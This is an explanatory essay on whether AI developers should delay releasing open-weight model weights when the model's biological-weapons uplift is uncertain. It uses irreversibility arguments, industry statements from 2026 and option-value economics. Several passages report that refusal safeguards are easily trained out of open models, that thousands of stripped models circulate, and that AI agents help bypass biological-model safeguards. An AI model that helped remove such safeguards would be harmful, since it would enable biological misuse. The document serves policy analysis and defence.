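# Irreversible release of AI model weights when biological risk is uncertain

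## Open weights, biological uplift and the argument from irreversibility

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published such models, and universities, small companies and hobbyists now run systems that they could never have afforded to train. A developer can withdraw a model that it offers only as an online service, but it cannot take back one that it has published. This is a minor concern for most models and a serious one when a model might help someone make a biological weapon and nobody can say how much. Some people think that the developer should then wait, because it can still publish later but cannot undo a release. Others think that waiting has greater drawbacks, or yields less information, than this argument assumes.

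### Weights and access to them

A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. The weights contain what the model has learned, and people can copy them like any other file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code.

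Developers can also offer a model without releasing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes seven levels of access. At the first, no outsider can use the model. At the next three, the model stays on the company's computers, and outsiders use it through an application such as a chatbot, through a programming interface, or through an interface that also lets them adjust the model for their own purposes. At the last three, people can download the weights, with or without the training data and code. The middle three levels amount to controlled access, meaning that people use the model through a service its developer can monitor, change or withdraw.

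If a problem comes to light while a developer still controls access to its model, the developer can update its safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Once others have the weights, it can do none of this to their copies. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind several of the best-known open models, now tests it without the guardrails that run on the company's servers, because those guardrails are not part of the weights, as 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

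The weights retain any refusal behavior the developer trained into the model, but users can train it out. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank, reports that her team evaluated a few open-weight models. The team found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

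### What biological uplift means

Biological uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm when they use a model in addition to the other resources available to them. If p₀ is the person's chance of success with those other resources alone, and p₁ is their chance with the model as well, their uplift is p₁ − p₀.

This subtraction makes uplift different from an exam score. A model can answer a hard virology question correctly and give no uplift, because a textbook or an older model would have supplied the same answer. A correct answer also gives no uplift to someone who would fail at the laboratory work either way, or to an expert who would have succeeded alone. Guerra makes the related point that getting information out of a model is only one small step. An attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test an agent, weaponise it and release it, and faces barriers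 throughout.

That does not make the information harmless. V. Anantha Nageswaran, chief economic adviser to the Government of India, argued in Mint that most of the knowledge needed to produce a pathogen has long been in books and papers. In his view, the difficulty of using that knowledge protected people, because it took training, tacit skill and trial and error. A capable model, he argued, reduces that difficulty when it troubleshoots a failing step or stands in for a mentor. On this account, evaluators should measure how much failure a model saves its user, which a count of disclosed secrets would not capture.

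Policy writers often speak of "marginal risk", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release raises risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Unlike uplift, which concerns one person, marginal risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and who they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, starts from the idea that an open model's risk has to be measured against its substitutes (other models or routes that give an actor a comparable capability), and expresses that comparison as a delay for each kind of actor. A developer adds little risk by publishing a model if its rivals have already published something just as good.

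Each published model becomes part of the baseline, p₀, for the next one, so a series of developers can each find, correctly, that their own release adds little risk while the total climbs. The *Report* similarly warns that increases which look acceptable individually can compound into a substantial one.

### The argument in numbered steps

Suppose a developer has finished a model. It can publish the weights this week, or offer the model through its own service for some months and then reconsider whether to publish them. The argument from irreversibility runs as follows.

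1. Nobody can undo a release. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor a government can collect all the copies.
2. Nobody knows how much biological uplift the model would give.
3. The possible harm is very large.
4. The developer can end a delay later by publishing.
5. So, when the other reasons for and against publishing are balanced, the developer should delay.

A choice is irreversible when nobody can later undo it without unacceptable sacrifice. According to premises 1 and 4, publishing is irreversible and waiting is not. A developer who finds that waiting was too cautious can still publish, but has no similar way to correct a decision to publish that proves too bold. Premises 2 and 3 are the reasons this difference matters. If the developer knew that the uplift was negligible, there would be nothing to correct. If it knew that the uplift was large, that alone would be a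 reason to withhold the weights, and irreversibility would only add to it. And if the worst outcome were a modest nuisance, people could tolerate the mistake.

Some of the ignorance in Premise 2 exists because nobody has looked. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026 and found that only one met all four of the evaluation standards they propose, while most met none. The rest of the ignorance is harder to resolve because no one can run the full path to an attack as an experiment. Guerra calls the end-to-end risk "really hard" to test.

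OpenAI provided an example of premise 4 in July 2025, when it was about to publish its first open-weight model in years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests and a review of what he called high-risk areas because, as Gizmodo reported, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "[t]his one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The company gave no new date, but it published the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). So a developer can announce an open-ended delay on grounds of irreversibility and then end it. Whether OpenAI learned anything in the extra weeks that it could not have learned sooner is a separate question.

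### How much the conclusion claims

Under this conclusion, irreversibility is only a tiebreaker. It decides between options when the other reasons are balanced or cannot be compared, but not when either the benefits of publishing or the expected harm is plainly greater.

How modest this tiebreaker is depends on the words "cannot be compared". Exact ties are rare, but cases where nobody knows how to weigh a fairly certain gain for research against an unknown chance of catastrophe may be common, and in biology they may be the normal case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if developers open them, even with safeguards, and that others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if developers keep them closed. Someone who thinks such considerations cannot be compared will use the tiebreaker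 often, while someone willing to put rough numbers on both will seldom need it.

People often run the modest claim together with two stronger ones.

One is that irreversibility outweighs known benefits. On this view, a developer should hold back even when the case for publishing looks better, because a mistake would be permanent. Özcan and colleagues come close to this when they propose that developers open models only on credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks effectively. Under that rule, a very useful model with an unknown uplift would stay closed until someone produced the evidence. The tiebreaker would allow its release if its benefits were clearly greater. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead calls for developers to suspend or postpone a release, pending a new evaluation, when a model crosses a red line in a given domain. The tiebreaker is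 not needed in that case because the developer has already found a danger.

The other strong claim is that governments should ban open weights. Nageswaran attributes such a demand to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work and wrote *The Coming Wave*. A ban would cover even models that nobody suspects of giving any uplift, and its supporters have to show that it would reach the people it is meant to stop. Nageswaran doubts that it would, arguing that wrongdoers already have their copies and the honest majority would bear the loss. He rejects a general ban but would slow the most dangerous releases in biology and set conditions for them, because an escaped pathogen, unlike a computer virus, cannot be patched. His objections to a ban do not apply to the tiebreaker, since a person can hold that states should never prohibit open weights and still think that a developer who is undecided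 about a particular model ought to wait.

### The exchange of July 2026

Both sides of the industry put their positions in writing within four days in July 2026, prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Officials in Washington were considering measures against Chinese open models, and open-weight developers feared that restrictions would spread. All sides had evident commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) noted that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest firms use safety rules to keep competitors out.

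The industry letter, coordinated by Microsoft, followed on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some hesitation, OpenAI. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a published model and can hardly track or undo the changes that other people make. Even so, they hold that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed systems would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They ask policymakers to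 avoid "premature restrictions" that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

The defenders and attackers in that passage are in cybersecurity. The letter contains nothing on biology, so it is unclear whether the signatories think the same reasoning applies there.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, thinks it may well not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* confirms that his reply appeared on Monday 27 July. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and writes that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he thinks open models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails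 and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against the copying of American models through their outputs, both aimed mainly at authoritarian governments. He thinks tests, not prior assumptions, should establish whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He rejects the signatories' assumption that broad access favours defenders. In biology, he fears it favours attackers, because a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did when the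 United States rushed its Covid vaccines through Operation Warp Speed.

So the two parties agree on premise 1 and both reject a ban, but neither text contains the tiebreaker argument. Amodei's proposal implies a delay, since a developer has to hold the weights until the results are in. That delay would come from a legal duty covering all capable models, whereas the tiebreaker leaves close cases to the developer's judgement. The US government did not take up his proposal in the weeks that followed. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported on 5 August that American open-weight models were exempt even from the government's voluntary review of new frontier models.

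### Two replies and the premises they deny

The first reply, an objection to premise 4, is that withholding weights also has lasting costs, because the researchers, companies and defenders who go without a model may build on something else and never come back. The developer can publish after six months, but it cannot undo the losses people suffered or the decisions they made in the meantime. The signatories' worry about innovation moving overseas concerns a cost of this kind. If such costs are large, publishing and waiting are both partly irreversible, and the argument loses the asymmetry it depends on. Premise 4 needs little revision if they are small or temporary.

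The second reply is that a delay produces little knowledge when nobody can test the risk safely. The argument needs the ignorance in premise 2 to be temporary, because ignorance is a reason to wait only if it is likely to shrink. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Zhang quotes him and calls this a critical blind spot in current practice. The same objection applies to Amodei's remedy. If Krueger is right, mandatory tests could stop a dangerous release but could never fully clear a harmless one, and a developer who had resolved to wait for reassurance would wait indefinitely.

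## Establishing what a release makes permanent

Premise 1 of the argument, that nobody can undo a release, is true of the weights themselves, because other people keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. But the danger is not necessarily permanent. Some measures still work against people who have a copy, and many models give their users no dangerous help in the first place.

### What the developer gives up

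| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | It can switch the model off for everyone | It can delete its own copy and nobody else's |
| Monitoring | It can see what customers ask and look for patterns | It sees only the traffic on its own service |
| Account bans | It can cut off a customer and report them | People who run their own copy have no account to close |
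| Safety updates | A fix reaches every user at once | It can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep the old one |
| Enforceable safeguards | Filters run on its computers, where users cannot remove them | The filters stay behind, and users can train out the refusals |

Anthropic had to use the first of these controls in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. If Anthropic had already published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working even after it closed its own service.

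A developer has to notice misuse through monitoring before it can ban the people responsible. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up this source of evidence, because it will seldom learn that someone has tried to misuse a downloaded copy, or how far they got.

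Developers lose some of their ability to update a model's safeguards once its weights are released. Microsoft and Nvidia, both of which favour open weights, acknowledge in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" after publication and that retrained weights may arrive too late for new threats. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises their advice that organisations running these models should add their own controls, such as input filters, limits on use and human oversight. These controls will protect a hospital or a bank from careless or hostile users of its systems. They do nothing about a person who runs the model alone in order to do harm, because that person would have to choose to install them.

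### RAND's study of open-weight models

RAND's 2026 study examines refusals, the only safeguard in the table that is released with the weights. Guerra's team found that refusals were cheap to remove from models comparable to those at the frontier. She told RAND in an interview that obtaining a highly capable open model and removing its refusals "is within reach of many capable actors".

Guerra names neither the models nor the tests in that interview, which limits what anyone can infer from it. "Comparable" might refer to answering biology questions, planning laboratory work or something else, and each bears differently on uplift. She calls such evaluations "snapshots" and does not claim that her team measured how much closer a real person would get to a weapon.

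Other evaluators have found a similarly small gap in capability. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on cyber and biology tasks and put it a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it. The difficulty of removing refusals matters little for a model like this, because it has few to remove.

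The claim that removal takes few resources may not hold for the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes removal as uncertain at frontier scale and says it can often degrade the model. Both accounts could be right if the models RAND tested were smaller.

Most users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can often download a version with the safeguards already removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the usual name for such versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reported that the maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. These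 figures are his own, one person may account for several downloads, and many people who want a model without refusals have harmless reasons.

### What still works after publication

The weights are useless without a computer that can run them. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the trade outlet Forkast. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights occupy about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the model in memory. Someone with only a laptop could not run it, but getting the hardware would be a modest obstacle for a company, a well-funded group or a state.

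This barrier shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and engineers can also compress a large model into a smaller one by distillation. According to CTC Sentinel, the smaller model keeps much of the original's performance and runs on modest hardware, and a small specialised model routinely beats a large general one within a narrow domain. The article is about commercial uses, and it is an open question whether a distilled model would keep whatever made the original dangerous in biology. Still, a developer should not count on a model's size to protect the public for as long as the weights exist.

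**Takedowns.** A hosting site can delete a model's page, which will stop some casual users, but takedowns help most in the first hours and less with every copy made. The same toolmaker said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. After that, copies spread beyond any one site or country. SentinelOne and Censys, two cybersecurity companies, spent 293 days studying open models that people ran on their own computers and found thousands of deployments. About 30% of the host computers were in China and about 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax carried as *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). An American order to remove a model would therefore have had legal force over roughly a fifth of those machines. The researchers could count only the machines they could reach over the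 internet.

**Computing services.** People who cannot afford their own chips can rent them or pay a company to run the model. Often that company is the developer, as CTC Sentinel notes, and its customers remain under much the same supervision as users of a closed model. Other providers could check who their customers are and turn some away. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication "but only at the right chokepoints". Rented computing may be one, at least for a model as large as Kimi K3. Controls on it do not stop anyone who owns enough chips, uses a provider in a country without such rules, or settles for a smaller model, so they become less effective as the hardware barrier falls.

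**Safeguards built into the weights.** Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but a developer can also try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology from the training data. The resulting models did poorly on proxy tests of dangerous knowledge but kept their general abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore that knowledge. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that refusal training fails after a few steps.

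That is a large improvement, and it survives publication because it is built into the file. *The Open-Weight Problem* cautions that such methods are at an early stage and that researchers have tested them only at relatively small scales. They also come too late for the developer in this example, who already has a finished model and would have to train another. And a built-in safeguard stays the same after release, while the tools for defeating it improve. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports experiments in which language models made it easier to get around the safeguards of Evo-2, an open model trained on genetic sequences. The researchers think the risk from Evo-2 is probably low, because better biological models are already public. They worry that people will soon need only a capable AI assistant to defeat safeguards that used to take an expert.

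**Defences outside the model.** An attacker needs more than a model. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a 2026 RAND report led by Guerra, sets out nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One expands the screening of products that could be biological precursors of a weapon, and of the customers who buy them. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, identification of those responsible and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two are real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

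Publication affects some of these measures more than others. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a disconnected computer. But a supplier can screen orders without knowing which model the customer consulted, and a vaccine works the same whether or not the attacker used AI. The measures also suit different attackers. RAND's report suggests that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a state programme is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

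Outside defences are the only measures on this list that could become much stronger after a release, but the report warns that some will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. These defences can also weaken. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says that an attacker could get around any single layer, and lists help with evading biosecurity controls among the main risks of AI.

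The uplift from a published model can change after release. It falls if suppliers screen orders more strictly or if better alternatives make the model redundant, and it rises if people find ways to run the model cheaply or connect it to more capable tools. The developer can observe some of these changes but no longer controls them.

### How far controlled access can be reversed

The argument contrasts publishing the weights with offering the model as a service, which the developer can end. But ending the service does not undo everything that happened while it was running.

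Someone might already have stolen the weights. Zhang lists protection against theft among the measures that developers may need to take. A thief who posted the weights online would make them permanently available, as a release would, but at a time the developer had not chosen. It would arguably be worse if the thief kept them private, because a hostile group would have the model while researchers and defenders would not.

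Competitors can also train a model on a hosted model's answers, which is also called distillation. Forkast reports allegations of this practice involving Kimi K3. If a competitor succeeds and publishes its model's weights, some of the original model's abilities become public even though its developer released nothing. The copy may lack some of the original's abilities, possibly including the dangerous ones, but the original developer can't control which abilities carry over.

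Information is even harder to take back. When Anthropic banned the accounts it had caught, their owners kept the answers they had already received. A hosted model's safeguards also sometimes fail. Guerra points out that closed models "are not tamper-free either", and The Irish Times reports that technically skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced ones.

These points are consistent with premise 4, which says only that a developer who waits can publish later. But they show that waiting is less safe than it sounds if the developer offers the model to the public in the meantime. Controlled access lets the developer stop *further* use, and how useful this is depends on how soon the developer notices a problem and how much harm is already unavoidable by then. A developer that kept the model entirely to itself would avoid the problems with customers and copied answers, but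 the model could still be stolen, and nobody outside would benefit from it.

### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

People who argue about open weights often conflate an irreversible release, where nobody can take the weights back, with an irreversible harm, which nobody can repair, although either can occur without the other.

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss permanently in August 2025, after postponing the launch, and judged that doing so added little risk. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers deliberately made versions of the model as capable as they could in dangerous domains. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had itself rated below its "High" risk level. On biological benchmarks they matched the best existing open models or scored marginally higher. Zhang concludes from the same work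 that the release could add some new biological capability. The two readings differ over a small amount of capability. If the release in fact added none, OpenAI would have had no reason to recall the model, so the world lost nothing when the company gave up the power to do so.

Guerra's own assessment suggests that such cases have been common. She told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's biological capabilities are advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". "Most" allows for exceptions, and she was describing the field in general, not any particular model. Even so, her assessment is evidence against treating every past release as a permanent danger.

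Permanent harm can also follow from a service that its developer later withdraws. Suppose a customer gets crucial help from a hosted model in March, the developer bans them in April, and the customer releases a pathogen the next year. The ban ended the customer's access, but the deaths are still permanent. RAND's strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which about 7 million people are confirmed to have died. Guerra compares this with the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million.

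The argument for delay needs both kinds of irreversibility, and they must be connected. Publishing has to expose people to a lasting harm that the developer could have prevented by withdrawing a hosted model. A simple calculation with invented numbers separates the parts of this argument. Suppose that *n* people a year would use the model in an attempted attack, with an average uplift of *u* each. The developer would discover the danger after *T* years and withdraw the model if it still could. After *L* years, substitutes or better defences would reduce the uplift to zero. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody uses help received before the withdrawal to attack after it, and that hosted and published versions give the same uplift, although a hosted version with working filters would give less.

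- Extra attacks expected from the hosted model: *n* × *u* × *T*
- Extra attacks expected from the published model: *n* × *u* × *L*
- Difference due to irreversible release, if *L* is greater than *T*: *n* × *u* × (*L* − *T*)

If 20 people a year attempt a biological attack and the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 2,000, it adds 0.01 expected attacks a year. If the developer discovers the danger after one year and the increase lasts for five, a hosted model adds 0.01 expected attacks in total and a published one adds 0.05. The difference of 0.04, or about a 4% chance of one additional attack, arises because the developer cannot withdraw a published model.

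Permanence adds no harm if the weights provide no uplift. It also adds none if a rival publishes an equally capable model before the developer would have noticed any danger, since withdrawal would then protect nobody. The same is true if the developer would never have discovered the danger or would not have acted on it, because the model would have stayed available anyway. In this last case, the 0.01 from the hosted model remains and grows each year.

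The harm also has to be irreparable, as it would be in a pandemic. If the 0.04 stood for thefts from bank accounts instead, the developer or the state could compensate the victims, and the permanence of the weights would matter less.

Even a large and lasting harm does not settle whether to publish. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that would significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that open models at that level might cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. Its author believes the benefits would still be greater, mainly because open models would reduce a later risk of people losing control of AI, but would not actively campaign for such releases because the deaths are so many and the benefits so uncertain. One can reject that judgement and still accept its starting point that the danger begins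 at a certain level of capability. Below that level, a developer can publish permanently and do no biological harm. The difficulty in premise 2 is that the developer does not know whether its model is below that level.

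## Calculating the value of waiting

A developer that still holds a model's weights can act on what it later learns about the danger. Holding them is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits and harms would suggest, and economists call the difference option value. Its size depends on how much the developer can expect to learn. The argument from irreversibility doesn't include an estimate of this.

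### Forests and ring roads

The idea that waiting has a calculable value comes from two papers about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a wilderness that could not be restored once developed. The benefits of preserving it are uncertain, but people will know more about them in future. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis averages over the possibilities and recommends development if the average favours it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this undervalues preservation, because preserving the wilderness now lets people decide again when they know more.

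Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who would be indifferent between a certain 100 and an even chance of 200 or nothing. Waiting therefore has option value even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, because being able to respond to news raises that average.

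According to the OECD, a delay has this kind of value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Premise 1 of the argument about open weights covers irreversibility and premise 2 covers uncertainty, but no premise covers the opportunity to learn. Bernanke's rule for businesses in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) also depends on learning. A business should commit to an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

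### The two-period formula

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the formula for two periods and one all-or-nothing choice. His decision-maker can preserve an ecosystem or alter it for good. The same formula fits a developer that can hold a model's weights or publish them:

- *x*₁ is the developer's choice now: 1 if it publishes, 0 if it holds the weights.
- *x*₂ is its choice in the second period. If *x*₁ was 1, *x*₂ must be 1 too, because the developer cannot take the weights back.
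- *θ* is what the developer does not know, in this case whether the model is dangerous.
- *u*₁(*x*₁) is the benefit minus the harm in the first period.
- *u*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, *θ*) is the benefit minus the harm from then on, at its value today.
- E is the expected value, the average over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by their probabilities.
- max means that the developer picks whichever *x*₂ gives the higher result.

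The three values to compare are:

- Publish now: *V*(publish) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, *θ*)]
- Wait and learn *θ* before choosing again: *V*(learn) = *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, *θ*)]
- Wait and choose again without having learned anything: *V*(blind) = *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, *θ*)]

The last two differ only in the order of E and max. A developer that expects to learn can plan the best response to each possible discovery and then average over the discoveries. One that expects to learn nothing has to average first and make a single choice that covers every case. Option value is the difference:

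Option value = *V*(learn) − *V*(blind)

It is never negative, because a developer that learns something can always ignore it.

The developer should wait if *V*(learn) is greater than *V*(publish). Traeger also breaks this comparison into parts, using never publishing as the baseline. The net present value (NPV) is what the developer gains by publishing now instead of never. The "simple option value" is what it gains from still being able to publish in the second period, even if it has learned nothing by then. The developer should wait if the option value and the simple option value together exceed the NPV. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis checks only whether the NPV is positive, so it leaves out the possibility of publishing later.

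### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model will be useful for ten years and that publishing it brings 10 units of benefit a year. There is a 0.1 probability that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a single loss of 1,000 units. For simplicity, assume that a unit next year counts as much as a unit today, that nobody benefits from the model until the developer publishes it, and that a year's delay doesn't change the size of the possible loss.

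- Publish now: (10 × 10) − (0.1 × 1,000) = 100 − 100 = 0
- Never publish: 0
- Wait a year for a perfect test, then publish only if the model is safe: 0.9 × 90 = 81
- Wait a year, learn nothing and publish anyway: 90 − 100 = −10

Publishing now and never publishing both have an expected value of 0, so the tiebreaker applies between them. Waiting for the test is much better than either, with an expected value of 81. Compared with publishing now, waiting avoids an expected loss of 100, but it gives up 10 units of expected benefit from a dangerous model, which would have been useful as well as harmful, and another 9 because a safe model comes out a year late.

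If the developer learns nothing during the year, it faces almost the same choice as before, with one fewer good year. Publishing late is worth −10, so its best option is never to publish, for a total of 0. That is no better than publishing at the start. The option value of the perfect test is therefore 81 − 0 = 81. Subtracting −10 instead would give 91, which overstates the test's value because a sensible developer with no new information would choose not to publish.

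The release is equally irreversible in both cases, so irreversibility breaks the tie only if the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision. A real test would sometimes be wrong, so its value is between 0 and 81.

Traeger works through a case with the same structure. A project costs 1 and returns either 2 or nothing, with equal probability, so its NPV is 0. Someone who waits one period learns which return the project will give, and invests only if it will be 2. The value of waiting is ½*β*, where *β* is the value today of one unit received next period. As in the release example, all of this value comes from learning, and the simple option value is zero.

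These results depend heavily on the probability of danger. In the table below, "wait, learn nothing" assumes that the developer makes the better of its two uninformed choices at the end of the year.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait for a perfect test | Option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 80 | 89.1 | 9.1 | Publish now |
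| 0.05 | 50 | 40 | 85.5 | 45.5 | Wait for the test |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 81 | Wait for the test |
| 0.20 | −100 | 0 | 72 | 72 | Wait for the test |

At a probability of 0.05, publishing now has an expected net benefit of 50, so a developer choosing only between publishing now and never publishing would go ahead. It should still wait, because the test is worth more than the loss from a year's delay. The modest version of the argument, in which irreversibility decides only close cases, therefore understates the case for waiting here. If a good test really is coming, waiting for it can be better even when publishing now is clearly better than never publishing.

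The first row shows the opposite case, because even a perfect test isn't worth a year's delay when the probability is below about 1.1%. Traeger has a similar example in which the successful project returns 4 instead of 2. The NPV is then 1 and the value of waiting is 1.5*β*, so the decision-maker should wait only if *β* is more than two-thirds. With a lower *β*, waiting still has an option value, but the loss from delay is larger.

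Option value peaks at 81.9, when the probability is 0.09. At that probability, a developer that has waited a year and learned nothing would be exactly undecided about whether to publish. Information is most useful then because either result will settle the question, whereas a developer that is already nearly sure will probably get the result it expected. So the tiebreaker applies in roughly the right place, but the reason given for it is wrong. Close decisions favour delay because new evidence is most likely to change them.

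Other sources may give a different "option value" for the same decision. This section uses what Traeger calls quasi-option value. The option value of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which comes from the study of business investment, is the best result available when waiting is possible minus the best result available when the choice is now or never. Both definitions give 81 in the base example, but at a probability of 0.05 the Dixit–Pindyck value is 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, while the quasi-option value is 45.5. Both lead to the same decision when used properly. The Dixit–Pindyck value already accounts for what the developer could get by publishing now, so a person who compares it with the NPV again will wait too rarely.

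### Counting permanence once

An analyst can easily count the permanence of a release twice. Traeger points out that acting now has the same value whether or not the decision-maker expects to learn more, because no choice remains afterwards. In the base example, publishing is worth 0 whether or not a test is expected. That 0 already includes the full loss of 1,000, which represents all the harm the permanent weights would ever do. Someone who breaks the tie by subtracting another 50 units because the weights can't be recalled is counting some of that harm again.

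In the earlier example of 20 attackers a year, this error nearly doubles the expected number of attacks. The published model's total of 0.05 already includes the 0.04 due to irreversible release, so a critic who adds another 0.04 "for irreversibility" gets 0.09.

Sometimes the addition is correct. If an evaluator estimated only the harm a model would do in its first year, which is 0.01 in that example, anyone using the estimate to decide about a permanent release would have to add the 0.04 for the following four years. Whether to add further harm for permanence therefore depends on the period the estimate covers, which a published risk assessment should give.

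When the estimate does cover the model's whole life, publishing has one further drawback, the lost chance to adjust. In the base example, this loss is 81. It should be counted only once, either added to the value of waiting or subtracted from the value of publishing. Doing both would make the advantage of waiting appear to be 162, twice its actual size.

Publishing the weights gives up the chance to decide after seeing test results. That chance has no value to a company that would publish, or refuse to publish, whatever the tests found.

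### When more information does not favour waiting

In the base example, the developer either publishes the weights or doesn't. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that, for choices like this, the prospect of more information never weakens the case for waiting. Epstein imagined a person who makes one choice, receives a signal about the world, and then makes another. One signal is more informative than another if anyone facing any decision would do at least as well with it. A more informative signal raises the value of waiting or leaves it unchanged, and doesn't affect the value of an irreversible choice. So if waiting is the better choice with a less informative signal, it is also the better choice with a more informative one. Epstein called the result "trivial to derive" and was more interested in choices of degree.

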